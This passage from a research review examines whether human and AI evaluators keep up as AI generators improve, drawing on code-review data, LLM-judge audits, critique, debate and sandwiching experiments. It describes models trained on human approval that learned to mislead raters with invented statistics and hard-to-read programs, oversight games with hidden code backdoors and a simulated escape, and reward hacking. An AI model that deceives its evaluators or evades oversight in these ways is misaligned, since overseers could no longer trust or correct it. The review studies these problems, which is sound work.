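| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers wrote as much as before, but they had much more code to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

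Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss unnoticed bugs, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The result also doesn't show that AI review worked as well as human review. Human reviewers may rarely have caught the problems that cause reversals, and the company had no comparable group of developers whose code went without AI review.

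#### Fewer comments per line

The same pattern appears in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from more than 2,000 code repositories. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they wrote for code in early 2024. For code with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so the second group probably includes some AI-written code.

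Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output grew to about 2.8 times its earlier level. At 36% to 46% of the old commenting rate, that much code would draw 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with averages over all projects, but it fits the company's record, which shows that people comment about as much as they used to on nearly three times as many lines.

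People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. The share fell only for accounts that submit changes in bulk, to below 30%.

Bodkin and colleagues treat comments as a rough sign of attention, but the decline could be harmless, because human reviewers have less to comment on if an AI has already removed the small mistakes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 71% of developers at a large software company said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as a change's design and purpose.

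In the same survey, 47% of developers who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Of those who described their use of AI in review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Different groups of respondents answered these two questions, so the survey can't show whether the developers who reported better reviews were also doing less thorough ones than they wanted. People who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because heavy workloads lead people to use AI, not because AI adds to the workload.

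#### Comments that are not reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular open-source projects. About 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed most of the rest. Only about 16% had any comment from a person.

Duma and colleagues found that people commented on about 30% of both AI-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. This does not establish equal scrutiny, because 26% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. They also counted remarks like "thanks" as review, so the share of comments that evaluate the code is even lower for both kinds.

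### Customer-service agents with audited labels

One deployment has something close to a gold label because senior reviewers audit a sample of the evaluators' decisions. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An evaluator decides whether the agent completed the customer's task and, if it did not, whether the agent failed or the business had never supplied the necessary information.

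The assisted method works as follows.

1. An AI judge and a human reviewer label the same conversation separately.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.

On whether the agent had completed the task, this method was more accurate than the AI judge or the human reviewer alone.

| Agent | Human alone | AI judge alone | Assisted method |
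|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.9% | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

These results meet the strict definition of complementarity, which few of the trials did. For agent A, the human reviewer too often counted failed tasks as completed, while the judge too often counted completed tasks as failed. The reviewer also formed an opinion before seeing the judge's, so the judge couldn't influence it.

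Still, the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the AI. The assisted method also sends hard cases to a third, more skilled person, and two human reviewers with the same third person might have done as well. Luo and Gao give no margins of error. The percentages for agent A are consistent with a sample of only 78 conversations, in which the assisted method would have been right on 64 and the judge on 59.

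#### An AI judge that detected nothing

To follow evaluators over time, Luo and Gao use the net detection rate. For failures, this is the catch rate minus the share of conversations without a failure that the evaluator wrongly flags. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. The measure also shows how far an evaluator understates change, because

share flagged = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × true share of failures.

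Suppose a judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of the other conversations, for a net detection rate of 0.5. If the true share of failures falls from 30% to 20%, the share that the judge flags falls from 25% to 20%, so a team relying on the judge would see half of the improvement.

Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year when the first audit measured its net detection rate for failures that were the agent's own fault. The rate was −0.022, no better than chance. The usual checks on the judge's separate parts had looked acceptable, and the human reviewers in the assisted method had made up for its weakness. Over three later audits the judge's rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the assisted method at the last audit. For failures caused by missing business information, the judge alone reached 0.69 and the assisted method 0.55, so the human reviewers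 seem to have made the judge's results worse there.

In a separate, continuous record for agent A, human reviewers and the judge both improved over four and a half months. On failures caused by the agent, the gap between them shrank from 0.48 to 0.09, mostly because the judge improved. Meta was revising the guidelines, updating the judge and retraining reviewers at the same time, so the record can't show which of these changes helped.

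The improvement then levelled off for ten weeks, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain on missing business information. After that, the human reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit had stopped measuring the reviewers, and that nobody should report a score for them after that point, even though full agreement could look like perfect performance.

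## Whether assistance keeps up as generators improve

Several things changed at once during Meta's audits. A test of whether assistance slows evaluator lag has to change only the generator.

### The test in full

Aided and unaided raters from the same pool look for errors in a weaker and a stronger generator's answers to the same prompts. Each of the four combinations gives a catch rate, and

slowing = (aided rate on strong generator − aided rate on weak) − (unaided rate on strong − unaided rate on weak).

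A positive result means that assistance has slowed the lag.

Practice could distort the comparison between generators. The unaided fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues improved over successive waves, so raters who judge the stronger generator a few months later might seem to keep up with it only because they have become better at the job. They should judge both generators in the same weeks, in random order. Researchers also have to choose between keeping the same critic, to test how long a tool remains useful, and rebuilding it from each new generator, to test the assistance a developer would actually have.

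The test also needs many errors. With 64 errors in each combination and catch rates near 50%, the margin of error on the result is about 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 400 errors per combination.

No published study appears to have run this test in full, though several have run parts of it.

### Two sizes of model and the same raters

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators, and gave them multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most of them. Some were the hardest ones from Chinese school-leaving exams in maths, and others were from a reading test for university students of English. The AI answers came from two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters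 (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The researchers suspected that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. Raters therefore worked at four levels.

1. They answered the question themselves.
2. They read two AI answers, with the reasoning, and then chose an answer.
3. They also read two AI critiques of those answers.
4. They also read two AI critiques of the critiques.

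Level 2 amounts to unaided judging and level 3 to assisted judging, which gives the four combinations needed for the test. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| What raters saw | Maths, 7B | Maths, 72B | English, 7B | English, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Answers and critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
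| Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| No rater (the AI's own answers) | 46.1% | 63.3% | 52.3% | 65.6% |

The raters' percentages are all consistent with a set of 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.56 points. In maths, raters given critiques got two more questions right with the smaller model and one more with the larger. In English, they got five more right with the smaller model and two fewer with the larger. These differences are far inside the margin of error, so they are only weak evidence that critiques became less useful as the generator improved. The drop from 70.3% to 65.6% at the fourth level in maths with the larger model is only three questions.

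These scores also count right final answers, not errors caught, so they can rise just because raters copy a better AI. The raters' lead over the AI's own answers is more informative, and it was smaller with the larger model at every level in both subjects. With critiques, for example, it fell from 10.2 to 7.0 points in maths and from 14.8 to −1.6 points in English. Evaluator lag would produce this pattern, but the comparisons share the same raters and questions, so they aren't independent evidence.

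A majority vote among several AI answers might achieve some of the lead without any raters. Where people judged other people's answers, the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that took the same total effort. On one English test, people who read critiques scored 60.9%, and a vote among people who had read only the answers scored 60.8%. The researchers did not report such a vote for the AI answers, so it is unclear whether it would have done as well as the raters.

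### Whether critics improve as fast as generators

To offset the lag, critics have to improve along with the generators. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with five models of different strength, each of which wrote and then criticised its own summaries. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. The strongest model may have written better summaries, or their flaws may have been harder to find.

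The stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than the weaker models did, even though the stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise. This was still true when the researchers counted only summaries in which labellers had found a flaw themselves. But that restriction removes every summary whose flaws the labellers missed, and evaluator lag concerns those cases.

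Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. The trend was less clear on synthetic tasks such as logic puzzles, and they did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which they had not used. McAleese and colleagues' larger code critics also missed fewer planted bugs. But leading models chose no better than chance on the research proposals in TASTE, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better judge.

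#### What a model detects but does not write down

A critic can also fail by leaving out a problem that the model can detect. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them.

- The model scores each answer for the chance that it contains a flaw, and the answer with the lower score wins.
- The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious and valid the critiques are, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

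The researchers then checked how often the chosen answer beat a single answer from the same model. Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the better answer would score 75%, because half the time the better answer is the one it is compared with, which counts as a tie.

If choosing answers by the model's scores works better than choosing them by its critiques, the model can detect poor answers without giving a person a usable reason. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries. It was about the same size for small and large models, because larger models were better at both critiquing and scoring. On synthetic tasks, scores worked better for puzzles that ask for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, while critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

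The gap doesn't prove that the models detected flaws their critiques left out. A model might give a summary a low score because its style resembles that of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, without having found any flaw. But if part of the gap does reflect real flaws, raters who depend on written critiques will miss some of what the model detected, and larger models alone may not fix that.

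This study compared five generators but did not measure how assistance changed raters' catch rates on each. Its comparison of aided and unaided labellers used critiques from only the best model. Labellers caught more hidden flaws with assistance, but this result does not show whether the benefit changes as generators improve.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Any study of evaluators who are weaker than the generator needs gold labels from a source stronger than both. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only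 at the end.

In the trial version, people used a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set came from school, university and professional exams. The second was about stories of about 5,000 words, and people had up to five minutes to answer each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
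| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat whichever did better alone, people or the assistant, by about ten points. This is clear complementarity, which is rare in the experiments on assisted raters. The way participants used the assistant may explain it. They asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and had it find quotations they could check in the story, rather than reading a finished verdict.

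Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters of real AI output can seldom do. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each of the two groups of five because those two people scored 84% and 89% alone, higher than the assistant. This kept the assistant's ability between that of ordinary people and experts, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

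Assistance raised both accuracy and confidence, but the two did not always match. On the exam questions where the vote was most confident, at 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

The study used one assistant, and participants answered questions instead of judging outputs, so it can't show a trend either. The design also works only as long as experts remain more accurate than the model. Judging may also get harder as models improve, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in two studies that it is not easy to help judges who can already see the output of an AI that is usually right.

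### Debates with more persuasive AIs

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge does not have to be as capable as the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the stories, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text.

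The study compared debate with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time.

The experiment also varied the strength of the arguing AI, making it one of the few to measure how a judge's accuracy changes as that AI improves. Khan and colleagues made debaters and advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. They used the same judge, GPT-4-Turbo, throughout. Its accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive and rose as debaters did. Extra persuasive skill helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

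If the same held for people, debate would help evaluators improve as generators did, rather than just fall behind more slowly. But the slopes come from an AI judge. In the final test, people saw only the most persuasive debaters, so it isn't known whether weaker ones would have left them less accurate. The human judges' mistakes are somewhat encouraging, because their most common cause was a poor argument from the debater on the correct side, which a better debater might have avoided. Usually that debater had chosen the wrong quotations.

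The debaters' advantage over the judges was also unusual, since it came only from having read the story. A future generator may instead be better at reasoning, with no passage to quote as evidence. A debate also guarantees that someone argues for the right answer, but only if that answer is one of the two being debated.

#### Mixed results since

Debate has helped less when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Short debates did not help people with difficult reading questions, and debates without hidden text did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. One 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two opposing arguments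 also did little in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where raters could search the web themselves.

Results on contested topics are more favourable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues studied 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

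The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the group started below 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that small, 57.6% is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Accuracy in such a group would also rise if the debate only made people unsure, so the comparison with the adviser, whose group started near 50%, is weaker than it looks.

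AI judges were already much more accurate than people before the debate, and the debate's effect on their accuracy varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The experiment used the same model as the debater every time, so it did not test the effect of stronger debaters.

### A scaling law for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and model. They had AI models play both sides of four games in which an overseer faced a model that tried to defeat it. In one, the model hid a backdoor (a secret malfunction) in a program and the overseer reviewed the code. The others were debate, the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

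Each player received an Elo rating, the system used in chess. An overseer rated E_G beats a model rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues assume that a player's rating in a game rises linearly with general ability, between a floor below which players can't play at all and a ceiling above which more ability doesn't help. They measure general ability using Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. That measure is awkward here because the users' votes would distort it if their ability to judge answers didn't keep up with the models.

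The formula can be used to estimate what a chain of overseers could achieve. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over a model of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the model. Against a model 500 points ahead in general ability, the overseer is 300 points behind in the game and wins 1 / (1 + 10^0.75), or 15% of the time.

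Now suppose the overseer first checks a model halfway up, which then checks the strongest one. At each step the overseer is 250 points behind in general ability and 50 points behind in the game, and wins 43% of the time. Both steps must succeed, so the chain succeeds about 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). A third step lowers this to 16%, because one more step can fail.

For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's much higher rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, a method that would almost never win the other games.

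The slopes matter more for human evaluators, whose ability does not rise with each new generation of models. A person falls behind only if models become more skilled at the game. In debate and the escape game, stronger models were hardly better at beating the overseer, which would let a human judge keep up. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

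This is mildly reassuring, but no person took part in these games, and the models were only prompted to be deceptive. Each published estimate for a chain also multiplies results from single steps, assuming that a mistake at one step doesn't make the next mistake harder to catch.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

A generator can become harder to judge without becoming more capable. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues (not the team that studied critiques of critiques), people judged the output of small language models before and after the models were trained on a stand-in for human approval. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to check answers about a long text, which they could consult. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run.

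The researchers tried two reward models on the texts, one trained on judgements of that task and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. The table gives raters' overall error rate and how often they caught the error on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training setup | Error rate before | Error rate after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
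|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Texts, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that raters could test but not understand. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Raters spent as much time as before on the texts and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become lazier.

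These figures nearly supply the unaided half of the full test. Catch rates fell by 18 to 24 points on matched questions, with raters from the same pool. But no rater had a critic, so the experiment can't show how much assistance would have reduced the fall.

#### The attempt to repeat it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the texts so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the generator could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the text. The generator could therefore earn reward only by sounding right. When the three researchers reran the original setup, trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

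Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer generator that could fit it. After these and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the setup with the general reward model and did not rerun the human ratings. They also found cut-off inputs in about a third of the programming tasks, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

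The original team defended the setup in a reply published with the forum version of the critique. They wrote that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that real raters can't check a long reference text for every answer either.

The human error rates are still a valid measure of how people judge such outputs, but it is doubtful whether ordinary training produces those outputs. The repeat experiment suggests that a generator learns to be right when it can work out the answer and the reward model can check it. The pressure to mislead should then be strongest where the reward comes from evaluators who can't check the answer, and these evaluators already lag there. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates this incentive, and say it has already affected products trained on users' feedback.

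Training experiments can test whether assistance holds up under training pressure, but the few so far use AI judges. The review by Carro and colleagues describes two 2026 studies. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task well) compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studies debate as a way to produce rewards, again without human judges.

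### Accuracy and volume

So far, lag has meant that evaluators judge each output less accurately. Evaluators can also fall behind because there is too much to read, even if they judge each item as well as ever. The two combine in a simple product:

share of all errors caught = share of outputs reviewed × catch rate on those outputs.

At the software company that He et al. followed, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the changes they review, and errors are spread evenly across changes, the share of all errors they catch falls from 53% to 41%. To still catch 53%, they would have to find 79% of the errors in the changes they review.

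Help that improves accuracy doesn't necessarily save time. In the experiment with the two Qwen models, raters who read critiques took about half a minute to a minute longer per question with the smaller model. With the larger model, they were four minutes faster in maths (out of about 25) and one minute faster in English. The law students who checked court papers saved 26% of their time, which would let them handle 35% more cases. That gain is useful but smaller than the increase in work for the company's code reviewers, whose workload had doubled.

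Routing increases volume more because people never see most of the items. If GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, as in the estimate by Agarwal and colleagues, the same raters could cover about three times as many statements but would improve accuracy much less.
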